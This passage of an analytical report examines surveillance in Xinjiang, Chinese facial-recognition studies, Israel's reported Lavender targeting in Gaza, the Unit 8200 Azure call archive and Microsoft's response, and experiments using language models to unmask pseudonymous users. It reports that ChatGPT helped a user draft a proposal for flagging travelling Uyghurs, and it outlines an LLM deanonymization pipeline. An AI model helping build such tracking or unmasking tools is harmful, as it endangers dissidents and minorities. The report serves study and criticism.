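| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
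| Under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Officials thus detained two-thirds of the people on the list, or about 2,300 a day. If they had sent people to the camps at that week's rate for a year, the total would have been about 815,000, close to the estimates of up to a million. But one week is a poor basis for a yearly estimate, and this one may have been unusually busy because the bulletin followed an order to send the prefectures more of the platform's data.

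The bulletin listed six problems with the checks. Some people had moved away, and some had phones that were not registered in their real names. Others were using documents that belonged to someone else or to the dead. Some were unknown or impossible to check, and public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". The list did not include harmless people being wrongly flagged. The bulletin treated people whom officials could not trace as "risks within risks". Public officials could clear themselves with a written guarantee, but the bulletin included no similar option for farmers or shopkeepers. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities thought almost everyone the system identified should be detained or interned.

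The authorities in Xinjiang seem to have cared little about false positives. Official documents ordered that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and officers had every reason to comply. An officer who cleared someone who later attacked a police station would be in serious trouble, but he faced no penalty for detaining a harmless person. The state, however, needed more camps and guards to hold the people it wrongly detained, and lost their work.

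The Chinese government disputes nearly all of this. It called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), and its embassy in London said there were no detention camps in Xinjiang, only vocational education and training centres. The embassy referred journalists to seven official white papers, one of which, from March 2019, says the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials have also said that their systems target terrorists "with precision". Xinjiang had suffered real attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. The authorities control information about such violence so tightly that outsiders cannot tell how much of it involved organised groups.

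The documents are probably genuine. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched every template he had seen. The government's account of precise targeting fits badly with its figure of 13,000 terrorists arrested across Xinjiang in about five years. In one week of 2017, it sent more people than that to "education and training" from four prefectures.

### The people behind the platform

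Collecting the data took far more people than checking the alerts. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch households. A campaign that started in October 2016 required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes, and there is no evidence that families could refuse. The 200,000 officials amount to one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, close to the Stasi's one officer or informant for every 59 East Germans. The comparison is rough, because the officials may have served in turns and had other duties.

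After Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's party secretary in August 2016, he introduced a dense network of street-corner police stations, an idea he had brought from Tibet. Adrian Zenz, a researcher who works from Chinese public documents, counted roughly 100,000 police and security jobs that the region advertised in about a year. No reliable public count of checkpoints exists, but former residents describe meeting them everywhere.

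Following up the alerts took less work. If two officials spent two hours visiting each person on the list, 24,412 visits would take about 98,000 working hours, or a week's work for nearly 2,000 people. Xinjiang had many times that many officials, but visits were only one of their duties. A Chinese official wrote that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that "their eyes are so tired and reddened". Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could keep up such labour-intensive investigations for long without automating more of the data collection.

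The platform also monitored the officials who used it, logging their GPS position whenever they submitted a form and scoring how well they completed their tasks. This made it hard for local officers to pretend they had visited a house. Officials from ethnic minorities also risked detention if the authorities considered them disloyal.

Xinjiang's police platform made investigations easy to order, and the authorities ordered so many that they needed a much larger staff. Xinjiang is therefore not an example of surveillance infrastructure replacing people. The platform could still have reduced the staff needed for each investigation or detention, since the Stasi never detained people at anything like this rate. But it is hard to separate the platform's effect on detentions from that of the extra police, who could have filled the camps from lists of mosque-goers.

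The databases were also less complete than officials claimed. When someone's identity card goes off-grid, the officer's menu of explanations includes "subjected to criminal detention" and "subjected to political education". Officers would not have needed to enter this information if the platform already had records of everyone the state was holding. The menu also includes the explanation that a person has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the platform might not be connected to police systems in other provinces, which would have recorded the arrival.

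### The national system

The rest of China has a less intrusive version of the same design. In 1998 the Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, which first linked population databases with identity card readers in hotels, internet cafés and stations. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) cites a local official in Sichuan, who described what happens when a blacklisted petitioner, someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities, books a ticket to Beijing. The system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Several programmes then installed street cameras, and the police later added facial recognition. By 2022 the country had hundreds of millions of cameras, according to Axios' *Beijing is creating a digital surveillance-based governance model* (2022).

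Specialists argue that this system depends on people as well as cameras, contrary to the popular impression. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that control in China owes less to facial recognition and GPS tracking than to the party's large organisation of people, as he explained in an interview with Cheung (2024). Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, likewise describe a merger of digital technology and grassroots organisations.

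Digital surveillance may still have a political advantage over informants. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, argues that people find it less offensive because no other person intrudes on their private life. He gave college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance operations, and found that digital methods were less likely than in-person ones to undermine trust between people. The finding is relevant to the East German evidence that informants caused lasting distrust. But the study measured students' reactions to descriptions of surveillance, so it provides little evidence about families in Xinjiang, who had cameras outside and officials staying in their homes.

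### Facial recognition and unrest

Police buy more surveillance equipment in places with a lot of unrest, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the equipment caused protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem. They combined about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They identified contracts with 7,837 firms that make facial recognition products, and studied 344 prefectures, the level of government between province and county.

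When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial recognition by its police and other security agencies rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Going by the paper's summary statistics, about 18 extra incidents led to about 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

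To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the economists used weather as a cause of unrest unrelated to the police. On a day when there is unrest somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city affects whether people there join in. The economists used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. They then tested whether the same weather favourable to unrest led to fewer incidents in prefectures whose police already owned more facial recognition.

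When police had a stock of facial recognition technology one standard deviation larger, the effect of favourable weather on the number of incidents fell by about a quarter. If such weather would normally bring ten extra incidents, a prefecture with the larger stock would have seven or eight. A larger stock of both facial recognition and cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that well-run or modern prefectures were simply calmer.

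There are several reasons for caution. In the simplest version of the model, the main estimate barely meets the lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance, though it is somewhat more significant in others. The incidents come from news reports, and about three-quarters are demands or threats, including threats to boycott, rather than protests, but the results are similar for each type. Unlike the weather, the stock of facial recognition was not random, and a police force that bought a lot of it may have changed its methods in other ways at the same time. The economists checked several other explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and found that none explained the result.

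The study cannot show how the technology reduced unrest. Police might have arrested likely protesters, or people might have stayed at home because they feared being recognized. The economists also warn against reading their findings as proof that China's stability is mainly due to AI.

A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs rather than patrol jobs. Together with the drop in unrest, this is the best evidence so far that the technology reduces the labour needed to control a population, although in Xinjiang the platform and the staff grew together.

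### From welfare to arrests

In a 2020 article, Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented spends money on public services to keep the mildly discontented from joining the committed. Once surveillance reveals who the committed opponents are, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Suppose a hypothetical county has 100,000 people, 50 of whom would organise a protest. Enough extra welfare to keep the other residents from joining costs 100 yuan per person, or 10 million yuan in total. Detaining one person costs 50,000 yuan, so the same money would pay for 200 detentions. If more than one in four of the people the police detain are organisers, detaining all 50 costs less than the welfare. If the police are guessing, welfare is cheaper, even without counting the anger that wrongful arrests cause.

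Xu tested the idea twice, each time comparing changes in Chinese counties that got part of the Golden Shield early with changes in counties that did not. The first test used government spending from 1994 to 2007. About 40 prefectures won ministry awards in 2006 for completing the first phase, and Xu assumed the other 280 or so finished later. County spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in the early group than in the other counties, depending on the method, while welfare spending grew more slowly. The early counties spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million less on welfare, relative to the others.

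The second test used the 3111 Initiative, a street camera programme that reached some 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners in a database kept by a US congressional commission. Pilot counties each detained, on average, about 0.1 more political activists a year than the others, against a mean of 0.13. That is a rise of about 70% from a very low level, or some 60 extra detentions a year across all the pilot counties.

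The effect can still matter even though the number is small, because the theory is about removing a few key people. But the small number makes the result sensitive to who gets into the database, and the human rights groups that compile the lists probably miss many cases. Xu's method accounts for places where reporting was always poor, but not for places where reporting changed when the cameras arrived.

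The spending results have problems too. The prefectures that won awards presumably had capable police forces, which might have been getting bigger budgets anyway, and the data cover only two years after the first phase. Public security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. In the camera test, Xu used harvests as a stand-in for government support to farmers, and found that pilot counties produced about 5% less grain and 11% less oil crops than otherwise expected. He reasons that city cameras could not have made farm support more efficient, so the support must have fallen. But building over fields would also shrink harvests, and Xu's controls for population and industry may not fully account for that.

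The gap in political prisoners between the pilot counties and the others had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Cameras had also spread to counties outside the pilot by then, which would close the gap even if the cameras still worked as before. Their effect may also have faded somewhat. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people more obedient in everyday matters at first, until they get used to it and reconsider how risky disobedience is.

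### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that the Covid lockdown had trapped the victims, though officials denied it. Protests began in Urumqi, in the most closely watched region of the country, and over the next few days spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where many protesters held blank sheets of paper.

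Pei distinguishes preventive repression, which comes before anything happens, from repression afterwards. The surveillance system failed to prevent the protests of November 2022. As in Leipzig in 1989, the protesters had no organisation whose leaders the police could have arrested in advance. A platform that flags electricity use and new SIM cards could not have identified people who had no plans to protest until they heard about a fire.

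The surveillance system worked much better after the protests. According to press reports at the time, police in Beijing telephoned or visited people whose phones had been near the protests. Some of these people had covered their faces, but they could still be identified through their phones, which they had to register in their own names. In Shanghai, officers stopped passers-by and searched their phones for foreign apps, much as officers using the Xinjiang app are told to do. The police later detained some of the participants, a few of them for months.

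The crowds did not come back, but in early December the government dropped most of the Covid restrictions they had opposed. The economic damage and the spread of the virus were probably also reasons, so nobody can say how much the protests contributed. If they did contribute, the protesters won a concession even though the police could later identify many of them, because they acted together before the police knew who they were.

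### Language models and exports

Evidence that Chinese police use language models is recent and mostly indirect. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned several ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give warning when Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people were travelling. The Golden Shield was already doing something similar with petitioners' tickets, and the model helped with the proposal without processing any records. Since early 2025, local police forces have also announced that they are adopting models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These announcements deserve the scepticism that Human Rights Watch applied to the Xinjiang platform, whose publicity promised more than its app contained.

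A language model could take over some of the work that tired out Xinjiang's officials, such as writing reports and comparing people's answers with their records. A meter reading alone would not show why a family had used more electricity, so somebody would still have to visit unless the model also had data explaining the increase, such as a record of the family recently buying a heater.

Contracts with the police at home seem to help Chinese companies sell surveillance systems abroad. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals among the facial recognition firms they studied. After a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Chinese police have also bought foreign technology. Police in Xinjiang bought DNA sequencers from the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific, and Xu describes lawsuits in which Chinese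 political prisoners alleged that the police had tracked them with a Golden Shield built on equipment from Cisco, another American company.

Exports also include internet controls. A large leak of documents from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, reported by journalists and researchers in September 2025, showed that it had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with systems for monitoring and blocking internet traffic. Buying such a system or a camera network does not give a foreign government the other resources China has used, such as its identity card database and 200,000 officials to visit people at home.

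## Gaza: from intercepted calls to target lists

Police in Xinjiang visited the people their platform flagged, and usually detained them. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military used records of the whole population to choose people to bomb in their homes. The war began on 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian armed group Hamas led an attack on southern Israel. Around 1,200 people died, and the attackers took 240 hostages. Israel had long intercepted Palestinian phone calls, which it could do because it controls much of the network that carries them. Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, does this work and is comparable to the American NSA.

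The most detailed account of the targeting is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the systems spoke to the journalists anonymously.

### Scoring the residents

The officers said Lavender was a machine-learning program that looked for people who resembled known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The military gave it data about known members, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants.

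Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024, had described such a program in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious characteristics included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not mention Lavender, so Lavender may have used other characteristics. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Training on rescue workers' calls would lead the program to mark other people who make similar calls.

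Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said the number changed constantly because it depended on where they set the threshold.

At first the military used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Officers could then treat the list as an order, without looking at the evidence. The only remaining check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, usually listening to a voice, and checked dozens a day.

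That check could not catch the mistake when Lavender had marked a man because he was a police officer, was related to a militant or shared a militant's name and nickname. B. thought most of the mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, so that the phone number no longer identified the person holding it.

### Waiting for people to come home

A second set of programs tracked the people on the list. One, Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when someone on the list entered his family's house, and the officer marked the house for bombing. Officers said that people were easiest to find at home, because the surveillance system could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. Advertising data also link people to their homes.

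In the first two weeks the military entered several thousand people into these programs, including members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later it added everyone Lavender had marked. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Three officers said the military used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive bombs, and that the unguided ones usually destroyed the whole house. Commanders also set a limit on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill. One officer said it was up to 20 and another said up to 15. B. said the limit dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. Before the war, the military had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. Sometimes nobody checked again that the target was home, and the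 bomb fell after he had left.

According to UN figures that +972 cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the dead, belonged to 1,340 families. That fits the officers' account of strikes on homes, but Lavender's share of the deaths is unknown, because the figures don't show how many strikes began with it and the officers disagree about the timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, so it would have been nearly over when the military approved the lists. Another said that several weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza, the military extended the tracking to everyone marked.

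### What the military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this account. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) includes an opening sentence, absent from the IDF's own website, in which the military called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and others a misunderstanding of its directives and of international law. The rest of the statement makes these points:

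- The IDF does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.
- Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack.
- Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own additional restrictions.
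- Commanders assess the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each strike, never by category, and do not strike if the harm would be excessive.
- The IDF chooses munitions with civilians in mind. The clear majority are precision-guided, and unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries.
- Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and IDF policy on this did not change during the war.
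- Hamas operates from homes, hospitals, schools and mosques, and uses civilians as human shields. The IDF examines exceptional incidents.
- The IDF has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The military also denied to +972 that it had a kill list. UPI (2024) reported that military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets before operations.

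Much of this could be true alongside what the officers said, because the IDF was describing its rules and the officers were describing practice. The rules may have required analysts to examine each target even if commanders let them skip that step. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an officer whom the organisers introduced as Colonel Yoav, head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also insisted that people made the final decisions. The military may have retired that system by October 2023, but it has not said so.

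The IDF has been open about other automated targeting. In December 2023 it credited an AI system called the Gospel, which marks buildings, with helping it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The legal blog post Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The specific figures about Lavender have much less support:

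| Reported figure | Who reported it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked | Four officers | The IDF denies having a kill list |
| 20 seconds to check each person | B., about his own work | IDF directives require an independent examination |
| 10% wrongly marked | Officers describing an internal check | The IDF gave no error rate in its response |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different numbers | The IDF says it assesses every strike separately |
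| Only unguided bombs for junior militants | Three officers | CNN reported a US estimate that about 45% of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided |

Fortune (2024) repeated the main figures but could not verify the anonymous sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, similarly notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without seeing the systems. It nevertheless found that the evidence suggested the military favoured speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, the military never answered the detailed questions the group sent in May 2024. The same release describes personal information in the source code of the military's evacuation website, including the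 surnames of the largest extended families in each block.

In the officers' favour, several of them defended the system, so they were not simply critics with a shared complaint.

### When analysts stopped being the limit

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to cross-check the evidence that the target was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and phone number, and find out when he was home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the military decided to treat every member of the wing as a target, including thousands of junior members it had never tracked. Sariel's book had called the shortage of people who could find and approve targets a "human bottleneck".

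If the old procedure took one officer a full working day for each target, approving 37,000 people would occupy 148 officers for a year. At 20 seconds each, it takes 206 hours, or about a week's work for five people. Training another hundred analysts to find more targets would take months, whereas an officer can get more in a moment by lowering a threshold. B. said they did this on days when they ran short of targets, because their superiors kept shouting for more.

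When the number of civilians allowed per strike later fell to five, B. said, officers found it very difficult to attack because they could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. One officer said the military stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The tracking also became less useful as the war went on, because most of the homes it depended on were damaged or destroyed and nearly everyone had left them.

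The average error rate understates the harm of lowering the threshold. The 90% figure applied only to people who scored above the threshold at the time of the check. If a lower threshold added 10,000 names to the 37,000, and half of the new people were militants, the list as a whole would still be about 81% correct. But a strike on one of the new people would be as likely to target a civilian as a militant.

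### How much error an operator will accept

The reported 90% is the share of marked people who were affiliated with Hamas, so it already accounts for the false positives that come from searching a large population for something rare. It implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not affiliated, though the sample contained only several hundred people, so the true figure could easily have been a thousand higher or lower. The program would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants, which is surprisingly good for a judgement based largely on phones and contacts. The staff who checked the sample may have been lenient, since they looked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, and probably relied on much of the same intelligence.

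Whether a 90% list is good enough depends on how much the operator minds being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a marked person is a militant, *B* the value the operator places on killing a militant, and *H* the cost the operator assigns to killing someone by mistake. Attacking is worthwhile to the operator when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If an operator considers one mistake ten times as bad as one success is good, *p* must be above 91% for the list to be worth using, so even the reported accuracy would fall slightly short. If the operator considers a mistake a tenth as bad as a success is good, *p* only has to be above 9%. If the operator gives no weight to mistakes, any list is worth using, and accuracy matters only because bombs are scarce.

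One officer said the military treated mistakes "statistically." Another said that in war there was no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the military accepted the risk of attacking the wrong person.

The formula leaves out everyone else in the house, who probably made up most of the civilian dead. With a limit of 15 civilians per strike, the rules would have allowed ten strikes to kill up to 150 bystanders, while at the reported error rate only one of the ten intended targets would have been the wrong man. Some houses held fewer people, but even with five bystanders in each, a perfect scoring program would barely have changed the number of civilian deaths. If the officers described the approval rules correctly, those rules caused most of the harm.

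B. defended the program by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". That is a fair point if angry soldiers would otherwise have picked the same number of targets by hand, but they could not have, because nobody knew who the junior militants were. The more likely alternative was fewer strikes on family homes. The military could still cause great destruction without Lavender. According to OPB, it had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, many of which the military said AI had helped to select, and one officer said it also demolished evacuated high-rise buildings purely as a deterrent. But it needed automated scoring, or far more analysts, to choose tens of thousands of individuals.

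### A million calls an hour

In August 2025 the Guardian and the same Israeli publications described how Unit 8200 had stored the population's calls. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. After a wave of attacks in 2015 by young Palestinians, many of them unknown to the security services, Sariel had promoted what an officer who worked for him called "tracking everyone, all the time". One program from that period scanned text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and gave each message a risk rating based on its words.

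Recording everyone's calls required more storage than the military had. In late 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company agreed to give the unit a separate area within Azure, its cloud computing service. From 2022 the unit used it to store recordings of millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025) notes that some of the data may have belonged to other units.

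Previously the unit had to select people before it could record their conversations. Now it kept everyone's calls for about a month, and longer when it wanted to, so officers could listen to the past conversations of someone who had only just attracted their attention. Sources said that when the military planned a strike in a crowded area of Gaza, officers examined the calls of people nearby. In the West Bank, some in the unit said the stored calls had helped them blackmail or detain people. When the military wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, one source said, "that's where they find the excuse". No published account establishes that Lavender used the recordings in Azure.

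Several sources said the archive had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis, but it did not prevent the 7 October attack, whose planners had good reason to avoid mobile phones. Critics blamed Sariel for preferring new technology to older intelligence methods, and he resigned in 2024.

### What Microsoft found and what it switched off

Microsoft's first investigation, reported in May 2025, found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken its terms of service, but the company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025). After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September its president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli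 defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. It had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025).

The IDF had denied that Microsoft was working with it to store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's business records.

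Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, appeared in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. Microsoft and its lawyers had examined only business records such as invoices and messages, not the customer's files, so they established that the ministry used the storage but not what the recordings contained. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) overstates this by writing that Microsoft confirmed the Guardian's claims, but it is right that journalists found the misuse and Microsoft's own checks did not.

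Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files protects the customer, but not the millions of people this customer was recording. Searching every file for misuse would make a cloud company a powerful surveillance system itself, so the solution is not obvious. Microsoft chose to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

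Microsoft's staff may have been better placed than its auditors to know how the military used its systems, since some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the inquiry also examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in 2026, after the company had investigated whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems.

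The case partly supports the transfer claim. Azure is a general-purpose service that Microsoft sells to any business, but the Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers customised a separate area of it for Unit 8200 and added security measures the unit had specified. Microsoft could switch off the service, a power that nobody outside the Chinese state has over the Xinjiang platform. But switching it off probably did not destroy the archive. The ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, reportedly Amazon's, and Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, other cloud services and AI translation.

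Regulators may yet go further than Microsoft did. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Microsoft in Europe, alleging that the company's data processing had facilitated war crimes. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre has published an account of the complaint.

### A language model trained on the calls

A million calls an hour can be stored without anyone listening to them. If the calls lasted two minutes on average, hearing them all would take 33,000 people listening at any moment, or about 100,000 working in three shifts, which is more than the Stasi's entire staff in 1989.

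In March 2025 The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reported that Unit 8200 had trained a language model on intercepted phone conversations and text messages. The model was meant to understand spoken Arabic, including the Palestinian and Lebanese dialects, and to answer officers' questions about the people they were monitoring, as The Jerusalem Post also reported. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, had partly revealed the project in a public talk, saying that his team tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever had.

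+972 Magazine's *Israel is building a ChatGPT-like tool weaponizing surveillance of Palestinians* warns that the model could speed up incrimination and arrest. That danger seems greatest in the West Bank, where the military can detain people and, according to the sources, already searches recorded calls for reasons to do so. An officer could ask the model for an excuse to detain someone instead of listening to calls to find one. The reports described the model as still under development, and the IDF declined to answer the Guardian's questions about it.

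## Language models as analysts: identification experiments and the Pentagon dispute

Unit 8200 trained its own language model because few existing ones could process spoken Palestinian Arabic. For most other text, an agency can rent a model from a company. Current models can summarise a year of someone's messages, judge whether two accounts belong to the same person, and answer questions about people in ordinary words. An agency can therefore use them to interpret records and to identify the people in them.

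### Surveillance and spying

In his December 2023 essay *AI and Mass Spying*, Schneier distinguished surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts a woman under surveillance reports where she went, whom she met and what she bought, while one who spies on her plants a microphone and reports what she said. Phones and the internet made mass surveillance cheap because computers can sort locations and purchases without understanding them. Governments could also record everyone's conversations, but mass spying remained impractical because somebody had to listen. Schneier expected AI to remove this limit because it summarises conversations well.

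Novak's records show that she drove to Station Street, stayed for almost two hours and paid at a copy shop. Suppose the police also have her messages, including one that reads "bring the leaflets on Thursday". A keyword search for "leaflets" would find Novak, but also estate agents, parish secretaries and many others who use the word. A language model could read the whole exchange, compare it with the trip, and suggest that she was printing something for a group. It might be wrong, because the leaflets could be for a school fair that the message doesn't mention.

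### Matching accounts to people

Many people write online under pseudonyms. An investigator could always unmask some of them by collecting details they revealed, such as a city, a trade and a former employer, and looking for someone who matched. But this took hours per account, so most people were safe. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do this work.

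The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers had the names, links and usernames removed. A second model with web search then tried to identify each user, and succeeded with 226 of them.

Recall, the share of the people sought whom the attacker correctly identified, was 67%. Precision, the share of the attacker's answers that were correct, was 90%, because the model often declined to answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The same method identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, a large discussion site, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice there, probably because the advice seekers posted mostly about general software topics.

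The researchers also tried the method on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Of the 33 who discussed their past research, the model appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly. These numbers are less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

Searching the web for one person at a time is slow, so Lermen and colleagues built a larger system with four stages. A model extracts the details that could identify each person. A search program finds the most similar profiles among the candidates. A more capable model picks the best match or none. The last stage ranks the matches by confidence, so an attacker can keep only those with the highest confidence. The table compares this system with an older method, adapted from one that matched anonymous Netflix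 ratings to public film reviews.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of someone with a known LinkedIn profile | 987 | about 89,000 | 45% | 0.1% |
| Match one Reddit user's comments in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match one Reddit user's comments from before and after a gap of a year | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

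In the film test, users who had written more were easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

People who link their accounts to their real names probably care less about anonymity than those who do not, so the recall figures are likely to be too high for dissidents. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong matches should be about the same for everyone. That seems reasonable when the right person is among the candidates, but less certain when the attacker searches for many people who have no account to find.

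Suppose a government has the names and careers of its citizens and wants to know which of them write anonymously on a particular forum. Let π be the share of citizens sought who have an account there. Let *T* be the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, *M* the share of them whom it matches to the wrong account, and *F* the share of people without an account for whom it nevertheless gives a match. Then

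precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*).

Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their system would still find 9% of the account holders at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had an account. This requires *F* to be at most about one in a million, even if *M* is zero. But the test included only 5,000 people without a match, too few to support the estimate. Even the best possible result, no false matches, would occur about one time in twenty if *F* were one in 1,700, and precision would then be 1.5%.

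The system is more dangerous when the police already know that the author is among the candidates, for example because the author is clearly a resident of their country. Identification still gets harder as the number of candidates grows, with recall at 90% precision falling from 68% for 1,000 candidates to 55% for 89,000. Extending the trend gives 36% for ten million, though that is more than a hundred times as many people as the researchers tested.

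### Naming the author of a single text

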